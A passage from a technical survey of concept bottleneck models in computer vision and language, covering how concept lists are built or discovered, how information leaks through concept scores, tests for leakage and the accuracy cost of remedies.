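To estimate the divergence, the designer trains a classifier to tell the two sets of images apart. The more easily it can do this, the less reliable the concept scores are. The remaining terms account for the finite sample size and the error of the best single rule for both datasets. That error is negligible only if the concept means the same thing in both.

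Labels from a vision-language model avoid this shift because they describe the designer's own images, but they contain errors. Random errors can cancel out over many images, but the concept layer learns to reproduce consistent ones. For example, if the labelling model assigns "clouds" to every image it labels "sky", the concept layer will too.

VLG-CBM grounds its labels in image regions using Grounding DINO, a detector that searches a picture for whatever a phrase describes. A person can then check whether the region shows, for example, a striped chest, which makes errors easier to find than with a single score for the whole picture. The detector can still make the same mistake consistently.

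### Discovering patterns first

Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* that any list written in advance presupposes which concepts the network encodes, so their method, UCBM, extracts concepts from the network itself. It collects the embeddings of many image crops in a matrix $A$ and approximates it as a product, $A \approx UC^{T}$, where $U$ and $C$ have no negative entries. Each column of $C$ is a direction that recurs in the embeddings and serves as a concept, and $U$ records how much of each concept every crop contains.

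Discover-then-Name, a 2024 design by Rao and colleagues, uses a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that maps an embedding to a much wider layer and back, and learns to reproduce the original embedding while only a few units of the wide layer are active:

$$c = \text{ReLU}(W_e z + b_e), \qquad \hat z = W_d\, c + b_d$$

Here $z$ is the embedding, $\hat z$ is its reconstruction, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Because each reconstruction uses only a few units, each unit tends to specialise in a recurring pattern. Discover-then-Name expands CLIP's 512 numbers to 4,096 units, names each unit by its similarity to words in a vocabulary, and fits a sparse model that predicts labels from the units. The same autoencoder can serve many tasks. However, the procedure names every unit, including any that have no good name.

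The designer also has to decide how many concepts to keep. Schrodi and colleagues tried between half a concept and five concepts per class, and accuracy rose with the number. A sparse label predictor does little to shorten the explanation of a single decision. With 1,000 classes and about 30 concepts for each, the classes together draw on nearly the whole list, and all of their scores compete in every prediction. UCBM therefore puts a gate in front of the label predictor:

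$$\pi(x) = \max(0,\ \text{sim}(x) - o)$$

The vector $\text{sim}(x)$ holds the image's normalised cosine similarities to the concepts, and $o$ holds a learned offset for each. If a concept's offset is 0.3, a similarity of 0.25 becomes 0 and the concept has no effect on this decision, while a similarity of 0.5 becomes 0.2. A penalty during training keeps the number of open gates small.

| Dataset | Original network | Label-free accuracy | Label-free concepts per image | UCBM accuracy | UCBM concepts per image |
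|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.9% | 78.1% | 4,238 of 4,521 | 79.0% | 21 of 3,000 |
| CUB | 76.7% | 74.4% | 212 of 212 | 74.6% | 81 of 200 |
| Places-365 | 53.7% | 50.7% | 1,820 of 2,008 | 50.9% | 51 of 1,825 |

On ImageNet, the standard 1,000-class image dataset, removing the gate raised UCBM's accuracy only to 79.6%, but each decision then used nearly all 3,000 concepts. A post-hoc model with 112 concepts reached only 58.8% on CUB. Even 21 concepts are a lot to check for one photograph, and UCBM's concepts have no names.

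### Choosing concepts with the help of a teacher

AnyBottle, the method of Stammer and colleagues, starts from a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 units and keeps only the ones that a task needs. It relies on a teacher, an ordinary two-layer classifier trained on the same frozen embeddings. The first concept is the one that best accounts for the teacher's outputs. Each later round adds another:

1. A least-squares fit predicts the teacher's outputs from the chosen concepts. What the fit misses is the residual $R$.
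2. On the 200 images with the largest residuals, the program looks for blind spots, which are image patches that influence the teacher's output but not the current bottleneck's.
3. Concepts that are active in the blind spots of at least three images become candidates, and the program shortlists up to 30 of them.
4. The program adds the candidate with the highest score, retrains a linear label predictor and starts again.

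The score divides a concept's overlap with the residual by the concept's overall strength:

$$s_j = \frac{\lVert c_j^{T} R \rVert}{\lVert c_j \rVert}$$

For example, suppose there are four images and a single class, with residuals of 1, 1, −1 and −1. A concept active with strength 1 on only the first two images scores 2/√2, or 1.41. A concept active only on the first image scores 1, and one equally active on all four scores 0 because it does not distinguish between them. Selection stops when the bottleneck's accuracy is close enough to the teacher's, no useful candidate remains, or further rounds bring no improvement.

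Stammer and colleagues also make use of the order in which concepts are selected. They train the final label predictor with nested dropout, which draws a random cut-off at each training step and sets every concept after it to zero. The predictor therefore learns to work with the first few concepts as well as with all of them. For a new image, the program can add concepts in order until the predicted class reaches a chosen confidence. In their examples, confidence passed 90% after two concepts for a gorilla and three for a boxer dog, while a polar bear needed 14 to reach 95%.

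The table shows the number of concepts kept and the gap in balanced accuracy between the model and its teacher. Balanced accuracy is the share of images classified correctly in each class, averaged over all classes.

| Dataset | Classes | Concepts kept | Gap to teacher (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (varied objects) | 10 | 34 | +0.3 |
| Dogs-10 | 10 | 37 | −1.8 |
| Mixed-20 (animals and machines) | 20 | 76 | −0.3 |
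| Machines-15 | 15 | 110 | +0.3 |
| Flowers-102 | 102 | 166 | +1.1 |
| ISIC-7 (skin lesions) | 7 | 447 | −2.2 |

On all but one dataset, AnyBottle used fewer concepts than the label-free model, Discover-then-Name, UCBM and a fourth design. On skin lesions, Discover-then-Name came closer to its own teacher, but with roughly ten times as many concepts. Each design ran on a different pretrained network, so the gaps are comparable only loosely and the raw accuracies hardly at all. The selection procedure itself clearly matters. Random selection needed 231 concepts on average instead of 145, and the average gap widened from 0.4 to 2.1 points. (The method also works on text, where about 100 concepts came within 0.2 points of a trained teacher.)

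The results on skin lesions show how much AnyBottle depends on its autoencoder. The gap was 12.4 points when the autoencoder had learned from general web images and had no further training on the lesions. AnyBottle also cannot select a concept that the autoencoder lacks, and if the teacher relies on a shortcut, the bottleneck reproduces it. Stammer and colleagues disclose that they used AI tools to write code for AnyBottle and its competitors and did not systematically test all of it, so the figures need independent replication.

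### From prototypes to a few shared features

An older line of work changes the network's features so that a person can inspect them. ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues presented in 2019, learns prototypes that each stand for a part of an image. It compares parts of a new image with each prototype, and a final layer adds up the weighted similarities. The intended explanation is, for example, that the beak in the new image looks like a beak in a training photograph.

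The explanation works only if people and the network agree on what looks alike. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which they did not, and a third, by Baniecki and Biecek, in which a prototype network represented birds exclusively by prototypes of cars. Reducing the number of prototypes can produce features that restate the class instead of explaining it. PIP-Net, a later design, uses about 12 features per bird species, but many of its 731 features respond mainly to one species.

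The Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model, or QPM, forces classes to share features. Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, first train an ordinary network, with an extra loss that encourages its features to respond to different places in the image. They then choose 50 of its 2,048 features and assign five to each class by solving

$$\max_{W,s}\ \sum_{c,d} a_{cd}\, w_{cd}\, s_d \;-\; \sum_{d,d'} r_{dd'}\, s_d\, s_{d'} \;+\; \sum_d b_d\, s_d$$

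Here $s_d$ is 1 if the model keeps feature $d$, and $w_{cd}$ is 1 if class $c$ uses it. $a_{cd}$ is the correlation between the feature and the class, $r_{dd'}$ penalises keeping two similar features, and $b_d$ favours features that respond to a small area. No two classes may have the same five features. Finally, the network trains again with the assignment fixed, so that each feature adapts to the classes that share it. With 200 bird species, an average of 20 species share each feature.

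Each class score is the unweighted sum of five features, which makes classes easy to compare. In one model, Rottweilers and Dobermans differed only in a feature located on the head. When a photograph of a Doberman did not show the head, the model classified it as a Rottweiler, an error that a reader could have predicted from the features assigned to each class.

QPM was slightly less accurate than the unrestricted network, with 85.1% against 86.6% on birds, 91.8% against 92.1% on cars and 74.2% against 76.1% on ImageNet. Norrenbrock and colleagues cropped the bird photographs to the bird, so the bird results are not comparable with the bottleneck results on CUB. *DINO-QPM* (2026) adapts the procedure to a large pretrained vision model.

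### Splitting features that mean several things

QPM's features have no names, and many of them respond to several unrelated things. A feature assigned to both gulls and sparrows lowers the training error if it responds to either, even if the two birds have nothing visible in common. MonoQPM splits such features in a finished QPM without retraining the network.

For each feature, the program collects the training images that the model classified correctly and whose class uses the feature. It describes each image by the share of positions at which each channel in the network's earlier layers is active. Two standard projections, principal component analysis and then linear discriminant analysis, reduce this description to one number per image. If a feature has a single meaning, the numbers should form one cluster. The program fits mixtures of $m$ bell curves to the $n$ images and picks the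 $m$ with the lowest Bayesian information criterion, which weighs the fit $\hat L$ against the number of parameters:

$$\text{BIC}(m) = (3m-1)\ln n - 2\ln \hat L(m)$$

A class joins a cluster if its images' average probability of belonging to that cluster is at least half of an even split. With two clusters, an even split is 0.5, so the threshold is 0.25. One bird feature split into a cluster of white seabirds and a cluster of sparrows. The parakeet auklet, a small seabird, had an average probability of 0.66 for the seabird cluster and 0.34 for the sparrow cluster, so it joined both.

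Norrenbrock and colleagues found an average of 2.6 clusters per feature on birds, 2.4 on cars and 4.9 on ImageNet, so the 50 ImageNet features yield almost 250 concepts. To test MonoQPM on a case with a known answer, they trained models on birds and cars together. It separated the birds from the cars in every feature used for both.

The split is designed to leave the top prediction unchanged, so its benefit cannot be measured by accuracy. Norrenbrock and colleagues use conformal prediction, which returns a set of classes that contains the right one with a chosen frequency. Smaller sets are more useful. On ImageNet, at a frequency of 88%, MonoQPM's sets were on average 66% as large as the original QPM's with one common method of building them. The advantage over simpler splitting is less clear. On cars, just grouping similar classes gave better results than MonoQPM with the same method, though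 it slightly worsened the predicted probabilities. On a transformer network, MonoQPM also worsened the probabilities.

Smaller sets are evidence that the clusters matter to the model, but not that a person can name them. MonoQPM's way of deciding which concept an image contains is also partly circular. It takes the original QPM's highest-scoring class among those that use the feature, and switches on the concepts belonging to that class. If the display marks the "white seabird" part of a feature as present, that is partly because the model already favoured a gull, so it is not separate evidence for the gull. Norrenbrock and colleagues suggest that future versions read the active concept from the network's internal activations.

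### Recognising a bad concept list

A person can usually spot a wrong name by looking at the images that score highest for that concept. In AnyBottle's Imagenette model, the concept "gas-station fuel nozzle" was also active on several images of what looked like chainsaw handles. The concept consistently matched a mechanical part with a grip, so only its name was too narrow. The name came from an automated agent that generates and edits test images to check its guesses, for up to 25 rounds per concept. That is practical for a few dozen concepts but not for 8,192, and Stammer and colleagues still recommend that a person review the names.

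Another check is to edit an image by hand. When Schrodi and colleagues removed the saw blade from a picture of a chainsaw, the picture's similarity to the corresponding concept fell sharply. If a score barely changes when the named part is removed, the score depends on something else.

Some phrases on a written list describe things that a photograph cannot show. For example, a language model may well list "loud song" for a wren. CLIP still returns a similarity score for that phrase, and the score can help to predict the species, for instance because captions that mention song tend to accompany pictures of certain birds. Filtering out weakly matched phrases does not reliably remove such phrases. One test is to ask someone to mark the concept as present or absent in twenty photographs without knowing the species. If they cannot, users will not be able to correct the model's score for that concept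 either.

Long concept lists make all these problems harder to find. Nobody will check 4,238 scores behind one prediction, and long lists also tend to contain near-duplicates, so correcting one entry leaves a similar one unchanged. The skin-lesion model shows that even a selected list can be too long. A dermatologist would probably not want a diagnosis to depend on "thin dark body hairs on pale skin", but would first have to find that entry among the model's 447 concepts.

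## Testing whether predictions depend on the named concepts

A concept bottleneck model can score every concept correctly and still classify using information other than the named concepts. As Koh and colleagues described, the prediction relies on the input entirely through the bottleneck. But each concept score is a number with many decimal places, and these can carry other information about the input that a trained label predictor can use.

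### What a score can carry besides its concept

Take two invented sparrow species, A and B, which both have a striped chest. The encoder gives "striped chest" a score of 0.61 for birds of species A and 0.64 for birds of species B. In both cases a user sees a chest that is probably striped. The label predictor can still tell the species apart by computing this logit for species B from the score $s$:

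$$200\,(s - 0.625)$$

The logit is −3 for the bird of species A and +3 for the bird of species B, so the model gives species B probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95. Concept accuracy is perfect, because both birds have stripes and both scores are above 0.5. But the prediction depends on a difference of 0.03 between the scores, which has nothing to do with stripes. If a user confirms the stripes by setting the score to 1, the logit rises to 75 and the model assigns every such bird to species B.

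This is leakage, and Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two forms of it. Both definitions use the mutual information $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$. For a concept with true label $C_i$ and score $\hat C_i$, and a class $Y$, task leakage means

$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

With two equally common sparrow species, the true label gives no information about the species, while the score gives one full bit. Inter-concept leakage means that a score contains more about another concept than the true labels do:

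$$I(\hat C_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)$$

For instance, the "striped chest" score might also show whether the bird has a crest, beyond how often stripes and crests occur together.

### The findings of 2021

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* tested for leakage by training knee models with only one clinical sign each. An oracle that predicted the severity grade from the sign's true value had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the sign. Jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 of the joint model with all ten signs. A single score therefore carried nearly all the information the joint model needed, regardless of which sign it was named after. Independently trained models had errors close to the oracle's, between 0.58 and 0.79.

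Concept predictions can carry information beyond the named concepts even when the encoder and label predictor are trained separately. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained an encoder to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images of handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. They then froze the encoder and trained a label predictor on its outputs to tell odd digits from even ones. The true concept labels were "no" for every image, so a predictor given only those labels could do no better than guessing, which is 50% accurate. The label predictor reached 69% accuracy using the encoder's outputs.

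Mahinpei and colleagues attribute this to the soft score's dependence on how far an image lies from the encoder's boundary between "4" and "not 4", which makes the score reflect the image's position along one direction. In their data, the score for "4" had a correlation of −0.72 with position along the direction in which the images varied most, and that position alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy. Concepts defined by random boundaries also leaked information in this way, and using more of them increased the leakage.

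Missing concepts made the leakage worse. In an artificial task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, the answer was yes if at least two were true. The researchers gave a jointly trained model only two of the concepts. These determine the answer when they agree, but leave both answers equally likely when they differ. Predictions based only on their true values can therefore reach an AUC of at most 0.875. (AUC is the chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The model reached 0.999. Each of its two concept scores also predicted the missing concept, with an AUC of about 0.75.

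Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace such results to the training objective. The concept loss rewards a score from which the concept can be recovered, but nothing penalises the score for containing other information, so a score that encoded the entire image could still satisfy the loss. In statistical terms, training makes the score sufficient for its concept but not minimal. If they are right, a narrow layer with labelled units limits how many numbers reach the label predictor, but not what information those numbers carry.

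### When both parts are linear

Many bottlenecks built on a frozen pretrained network use a linear map for both parts. A matrix $W_c$ turns the embedding $a(x)$ into concept scores, and a matrix $W_f$ turns the scores into class scores. Two matrices in a row multiply into one:

$$W_f W_c\, a(x) = W a(x), \qquad W = W_f W_c$$

The whole model is therefore a linear classifier on the embedding. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, call this the linearity problem.

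Whether the concept list still restricts that classifier depends on the rank of $W_c$, the number of its rows that are linearly independent. Suppose the embedding has $d$ numbers and $W_c$ has rank $d$, which takes at least $d$ concepts. Then $W_c^{\dagger} W_c$ is the identity matrix. For any linear classifier $W$, the designer or the training procedure can set

$$W_f = W W_c^{\dagger}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad W_f W_c = W$$

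In that case the concept list constrains nothing. As few as $m$ concepts can be enough for this to happen if all embeddings lie in a space of only $m$ dimensions, as in the reconstruction argument of Schmalwasser and colleagues.

For example, let an embedding have two numbers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and let two meaningless concepts have the scores $a_1 + a_2$ and $a_1 - a_2$. An unrestricted classifier wants the class score $3a_1 + a_2$. The label predictor obtains it by giving the concepts the weights 2 and 1:

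$$2(a_1 + a_2) + 1(a_1 - a_2) = 3a_1 + a_2$$

The model could not compute this class score from the concept $a_1 + a_2$ alone. A concept list too short to meet the rank condition restricts the model to the directions in $W_c$, whether or not those directions match their names.

Tapli and colleagues tested this with CBM-Suite, their framework for building and checking such models. They used 100 ImageNet classes and three concept lists. The first list contained phrases GPT-3 wrote for the classes, the second contained terms from Wikipedia's page on Roman law, such as "jurisprudentes", and the third contained 2,500 random strings, such as "yeoxs". Linear bottlenecks were more than 85% accurate with either the Roman law terms or the random strings. The random strings outnumber the 2,048 dimensions of the ResNet-50 embedding they used, so that list is long enough to meet the rank condition.

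Tapli and colleagues then added a hidden layer with a ReLU to the concept encoder, so that the two parts no longer merge into one matrix. Replacing the GPT-3 phrases with random strings now lowered accuracy by roughly 25 points, from about 85% to about 60%, whereas guessing among 100 classes would give 1%. Because the model still classifies most images correctly from random strings, Tapli and colleagues go too far in concluding that the nonlinearity forces predictions to pass through the concepts. The nonlinear layer keeps the two parts from merging but still allows the leakage that Mahinpei and colleagues had found with a nonlinear encoder.

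The nonlinear model was also less accurate than a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the same embeddings. Tapli and colleagues narrowed the gap with distillation, training the label predictor to match the probe's class scores as well as the true labels. Accuracy rose from 82.27% to 85.47%, compared with 91.30% for the probe. On Places365, a dataset of scenes, it rose from 33.64% to 35.44%, compared with 47.33% for the probe. Because the probe uses the whole embedding, training the label predictor to imitate it may encourage the predictor to use information in the concept scores other than the named concepts. Tapli and colleagues say that distilled models still need testing for this leakage, even though the models' highest-scoring concepts look relevant.

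### Swapping in nonsense concepts

A reviewer can begin with the same swap, retraining the model with random strings or random projections of the embedding in place of the named concepts and leaving everything else unchanged. If accuracy barely changes, the names contribute little to it. The random list must be as long as the real one, because accuracy rises with the number of random projections. When Schmalwasser and colleagues compared equal numbers of named concepts and random directions, the named concepts gave only marginally better accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes.

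CBM-Suite includes a cheaper check that needs no training. For each image, it takes the 100 highest concept scores, converts them into shares that add up to one, and computes their entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{100} p_k \ln p_k$$

If all 100 concepts match the image equally well, the entropy is ln 100, or 4.61. A lower value means a few concepts stand out. On the ImageNet classes, the average was 3.66 for the GPT-3 phrases, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. The gap was much smaller on CUB, with 4.31 for the human-labelled attributes and 4.49 for Roman law. The values also depend on the vision-language model that supplies the scores, so Tapli and colleagues advise against a universal threshold.

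When the designer knows the exact rule that links concepts to classes, a reviewer can replace the trained label predictor with that rule. Schmalwasser and colleagues did this on Elements, a dataset of artificial images in which each of the 36 classes is a combination of shape, colour and texture. They compared several ways of training the concept layer.

| Source of the concept labels | Accuracy with trained label predictor | Accuracy with known rule |
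|---|---|---|
| True labels on the task's own images | 100% | 100% |
| True labels on visually different images | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP scores (label-free model) | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO detections (VLG-CBM) | 100% | 4% |

Guessing gives about 3%. The label predictors had learned to decode scores that did not measure the concepts they were named after, so the usual accuracy figure did not reveal the problem. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute Grounding DINO's failure to the drawings being unlike the natural photographs it learned from. They treat such wrong scores as a separate fault from leakage, since either can occur without the other.

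### Correcting the concepts

The next test replaces predicted concepts with their true values, a few at a time, and tracks the label predictor's error. If the predictor uses the concepts as named, the error should fall. Almudévar and colleagues found that the error of an ordinary bottleneck model could rise when they corrected many concepts, because overwriting a score also removes any other information it carried.

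A reviewer should repeat the test with a shortened concept list. When Espinosa Zarlenga kept only 22 of the 112 CUB concepts, several models that allow leakage hardly responded to corrections, though they did not necessarily have this problem with the full list.

At the end of the curve, where every concept has its true value, a model without leakage can do no better than a predictor trained on the true concept labels alone. Any accuracy above that level must come from other information about the image.

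Accuracy that rises as concepts are corrected does not rule out leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with no concept loss, but overwrote 22 of its units with true concept labels during training and penalised wrong classifications after the overwriting. The network became responsive to corrections and the 22 units came to track the concepts, with an average AUC of 0.81, but the rest of the network was as opaque as before. Responding to a correction shows that the label predictor uses the value a person supplies, but the predictor may also use other information.

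### Measuring information beyond the labels

To measure leakage directly, Almudévar and colleagues use attributes that are labelled in the data but left out of the concept list. For one such attribute $N$, they train two small classifiers. One predicts $N$ from the true concept labels $C$, and the other predicts it from those labels together with the model's scores $Z$. The measure is the share of uncertainty that the scores remove:

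$$\text{URR} = \frac{H(N \mid C) - H(N \mid C, Z)}{H(N)}$$

Suppose the omitted attribute is "red legs", with an entropy of 1 bit. If 0.8 bits of uncertainty remain given the concept labels, and 0.5 bits remain once the classifier also receives the scores, the uncertainty reduction ratio is 30%. The ratio would be zero if the scores carried no information beyond their concepts.

Ordinary bottleneck models had ratios of 28.1% on MPI3D and 18.1% on Shapes3D, two image datasets in which a few known factors vary. Concept embedding models, which pass on a vector for each concept, reached 43.2% on MPI3D, more than the 35.0% of a network trained without concepts. Irrelevant information also leaked in Shapes3D, where an ordinary bottleneck's scores removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation, which has no bearing on the class.

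A designer with 50 labelled concepts could hold back ten for this test. For designers who can't spare any, Almudévar and colleagues suggest measures that need only the listed concepts and the scores. One of them, the Oracle Information Score, compares how strongly the scores predict each other's concepts with how strongly the true labels do. Across models, its rank correlation with the leakage ratio was between 0.66 and 0.90, depending on the dataset. All these figures are estimates, and a small classifier can miss information that a larger label predictor would use. A leakage ratio near zero is therefore weaker evidence of no leakage than a high ratio is of leakage.

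### Checking where in the image a concept is read

The remaining test is whether a concept's score depends on the part of the image that the concept names. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, saliency maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and three saliency methods showed no dependence of "leg colour" on the legs. Independently trained models failed in the same way as jointly trained ones, although they had done well in the one-sign test on knees. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that one model gave similar maps for the brown back, striped breast and short bill of a Le Conte's sparrow, and that models could make predictions about parts that were not visible.

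These results are consistent with CUB's labels, which are assigned by species, so training on them encourages an encoder to infer parts from the species. But saliency maps are post-hoc explanations, and the 2021 paper acknowledges that they may be poorly suited to concept layers. Editing the image, as Schrodi and colleagues did with the chainsaw, gives firmer evidence.

### What the remedies cost

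The simplest remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before the label predictor receives it. The sparrow scores of 0.61 and 0.64 both become 1, which removes the difference between them. In the comparison by Galliamov and colleagues, jointly trained models reached 65.0% on CUB with rounded scores and 70.8% with soft scores. On AwA2, they reached 85.3% with rounded scores and 87.6% with soft scores. With independent training, rounded scores did slightly better on CUB and slightly worse on AwA2.

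Even when concept values are rounded, an encoder can still output "striped" because it has identified the species. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about their digit images. Twenty such values have over a million possible combinations.

Another remedy is to penalise extra information during training. The minimal concept bottleneck model of Almudévar and colleagues assigns each concept label a fixed target for the raw score, for example +3 for "present" and −3 for "absent", and adds random noise to the scores. Up to constants, the loss becomes

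$$L_Y + \beta \sum_j L_C(z_j, c_j) + \gamma \sum_j \big(z_j - t(c_j)\big)^2$$

where $z_j$ is the raw score for concept $j$ and $t(c_j)$ is the target. Two birds with striped chests now have the same target. In logits, the scores 0.61 and 0.64 differ by only 0.13, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 drowns such a difference.

For each dataset, the researchers left out some informative attributes on purpose. The table compares an ordinary bottleneck with the strongest penalty they tried.

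| Dataset | Leakage ratio, ordinary | Leakage ratio, penalised | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The penalty worked fully on the two controlled datasets, where it showed how little could be predicted from the listed concepts. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, it removed hardly any leakage and still lowered accuracy by 3 points. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lost accuracy should not count against the method, because it came from information outside the concepts. Weaker penalties gave the best results when a user corrected only some of the concepts.

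Galliamov and colleagues, whose penalty limits how much the concepts retain about the image in general, instead report higher accuracy on CUB for every model they tried. On aPY, a dataset of object photographs, accuracy rose from 79.7% to as much as 86.0% for a joint model with soft scores. Results on AwA2 were mixed, and one model's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 82.3%. The two papers' results probably differ partly because of their concept lists. Removing information that a complete list makes redundant can reduce overfitting, whereas Almudévar and colleagues removed information that the classification needed.

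The designer can also give the extra information a route of its own. A side channel $\psi(x)$ is a set of unnamed numbers, computed from the input, that the label predictor receives alongside the concept scores. With a linear label predictor, the two contributions to a class score can be shown separately:

$$w \cdot \hat c + v \cdot \psi(x) + b$$

If the named concepts contribute −0.4 to a prediction and the unnamed side channel contributes +1.5, a user can at least see that the side channel decided the case. To measure the channel's overall influence, the designer can replace its values with their training averages and count how many predictions change. The concept scores do not account for the predictions that change.

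Adding a side channel does not by itself stop the named scores from leaking extra information. When Mahinpei and colleagues added a spare unit for their missing concept, the unit did not consistently represent it, and the named scores still leaked. A designer would therefore need to combine the side channel with a penalty on extra information in the named scores, which Almudévar and colleagues propose for future work.

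### Whether leakage is a fault

Espinosa Zarlenga argues against trying to remove all leakage, because concept lists are almost never complete. A list is complete if the image adds no information about the class once the concepts are known, so that $I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0$. If the list lacks "scales", for example, the concepts are not enough to identify reptiles reliably. Lists are usually incomplete because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every useful concept. Generating the lists with language models does not solve the problem, since models built on them usually remain less accurate than opaque networks. On this view, a designer who wants an accurate model has to let through information beyond the listed concepts.

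The defence covers only what Espinosa Zarlenga calls benign leakage. Each concept's representation must split into a part that a correction overwrites and a remainder $R_i$ that it leaves alone. The remainders together must supply what the concept list lacks:

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

The concept's contribution to the prediction must be in the part that a correction overwrites. The sparrow score of 0.61 is a problem because it encodes both the stripes and the species, and a correction erases both.

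To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that measures the classification error after every predicted concept has been replaced by its true value:

$$L_{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_Y\Big(f\big(g(x_i \mid C := c_i)\big),\, y_i\Big)$$

The model can predict the class well in this situation only if the unnamed part supplies whatever the true concepts lack. The loss does not directly force each concept's information into the right place. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that training tends towards simple solutions, and that reading a concept from the place where corrections arrive is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

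The main experiment used the shortened CUB list of 22 concepts. A model with a side channel of 500 unnamed units, trained with a large weight on $L_{\text{int}}$, reached 73.31% accuracy, compared with 47.61% for an independently trained bottleneck. It predicted the concepts about as well (an AUC of 0.937 against 0.939) and responded well to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species. The side-channel model and the independent bottleneck shared 4.31 of them on average, close to the 4.45 shared by two independent bottlenecks trained from different random starts. Without $L_{\text{int}}$, the overlap was 2.01. The paper argues that if the usual measures show no loss of interpretability, the claim that leakage makes models less interpretable cannot be tested until someone defines interpretability more precisely.

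The experiment shows that a model can leak and still respond to corrections, but it is weaker evidence that the decision remains readable. Named concepts can have large weights without dominating the sum. If every input is at most 1, five weights of 1 contribute at most 5, while 500 weights of 0.05 can contribute 25. Adding the 500 unnamed numbers raises accuracy by almost 26 points, so for many birds a user who reads all 22 scores cannot work out why the model chose the right species.

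Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions, and that partial explanations are still useful. This reply does not distinguish explaining why a bird belongs to its species from explaining why the model gave its answer. Twenty-two concepts are not enough for the first, but if the label predictor receives only those 22 yes-or-no values, they determine the model's output, including its mistakes. A reader can then trace a wrong answer to two species with the same pattern of concepts, which is no longer possible when the predictor receives 500 further inputs.

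How much this matters depends on what the model is for. A birdwatcher who wants a good suggestion and a way to correct it does better with 73% than with 48%. Someone who must give the full reasons for a refusal, or check that a diagnosis does not depend on the hospital's scanner, needs to know that nothing besides the named concepts entered the decision. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that models may exploit such shortcuts, but leaves them outside the argument as a general problem of neural networks. They are harder to set aside in a concept bottleneck model, because ruling them out is one reason to build one. If a designer does accept leakage, a separate, measured side channel is better than extra information carried in the decimals of the named scores, since a user can then at least see how much it contributed.

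Completing the concept list would reduce the need for leakage. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) propose a way to detect missing concepts. They give the example of a traveller who believes the earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles, expecting one to grow as the other shrinks. Descending below the surface of a round earth shortens both distances, which the traveller cannot explain without adding depth to the list.

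The method looks for the same kind of contradiction in a trained model. It compares the directions of two listed concepts, $r$ and $l$, with an unnamed direction $j$ found by a sparse autoencoder. If $Z$ is the similarity between the listed concepts and $S$ is the similarity of each to the unnamed direction, the three are in conflict when

$$\text{sign}(Z_{rl}) \neq \text{sign}(S_{rj}\, S_{lj})$$

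Parisini and colleagues count similarity only along directions that affect the class prediction. In 50 simulations of each world, their score was significantly higher for the round earth than for the flat one (p = 0.005), while ordinary geometric similarity did not differ significantly between them (p = 0.12). The method can miss an omitted concept that is unrelated to the listed ones. Depth was missing from the flat earth's concept list too, and the task depended on it, but it was unrelated to the listed distances and so produced no contradiction.

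## Language models trained to have readable parts

An incomplete concept list is a bigger problem for writing text than for recognising birds. A language model chooses each token, a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and no list of concepts covers everything that can decide the choice. Classifying a text is easier because its topic or opinion may depend on a few dozen properties that people can name. Designers have therefore used a concept layer alone for classification and added unnamed units beside it for generation. Another approach, which needs no concepts named in advance, removes nearly all of the network's weights so that a person can trace the few that remain.

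All the models below are transformers. For each token, a transformer computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the token and its context. When the model generates text, an output layer turns the hidden state into a logit for every token in the vocabulary.

### Classifying text through concepts

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, put a concept layer between a pretrained language model and a sparse linear label predictor. ChatGPT wrote the concepts for each class separately, 248 in all for positive and negative Yelp reviews. A sentence embedding model $E$, which gives similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings, then scored each text $x$ against each concept $c_j$:

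$$S_j(x) = E(c_j)\cdot E(x)$$

This took under two hours for 560,000 texts, whereas having a large language model judge every concept took more than eight hours for 1,000 texts.

Because the similarity scores can be wrong, Sun and colleagues corrected them before training. If $y$ is the text's true class, the corrected score is

$$S'_j(x) = \begin{cases} S_j(x) & \text{if } S_j(x) > 0 \text{ and ChatGPT wrote } c_j \text{ for class } y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

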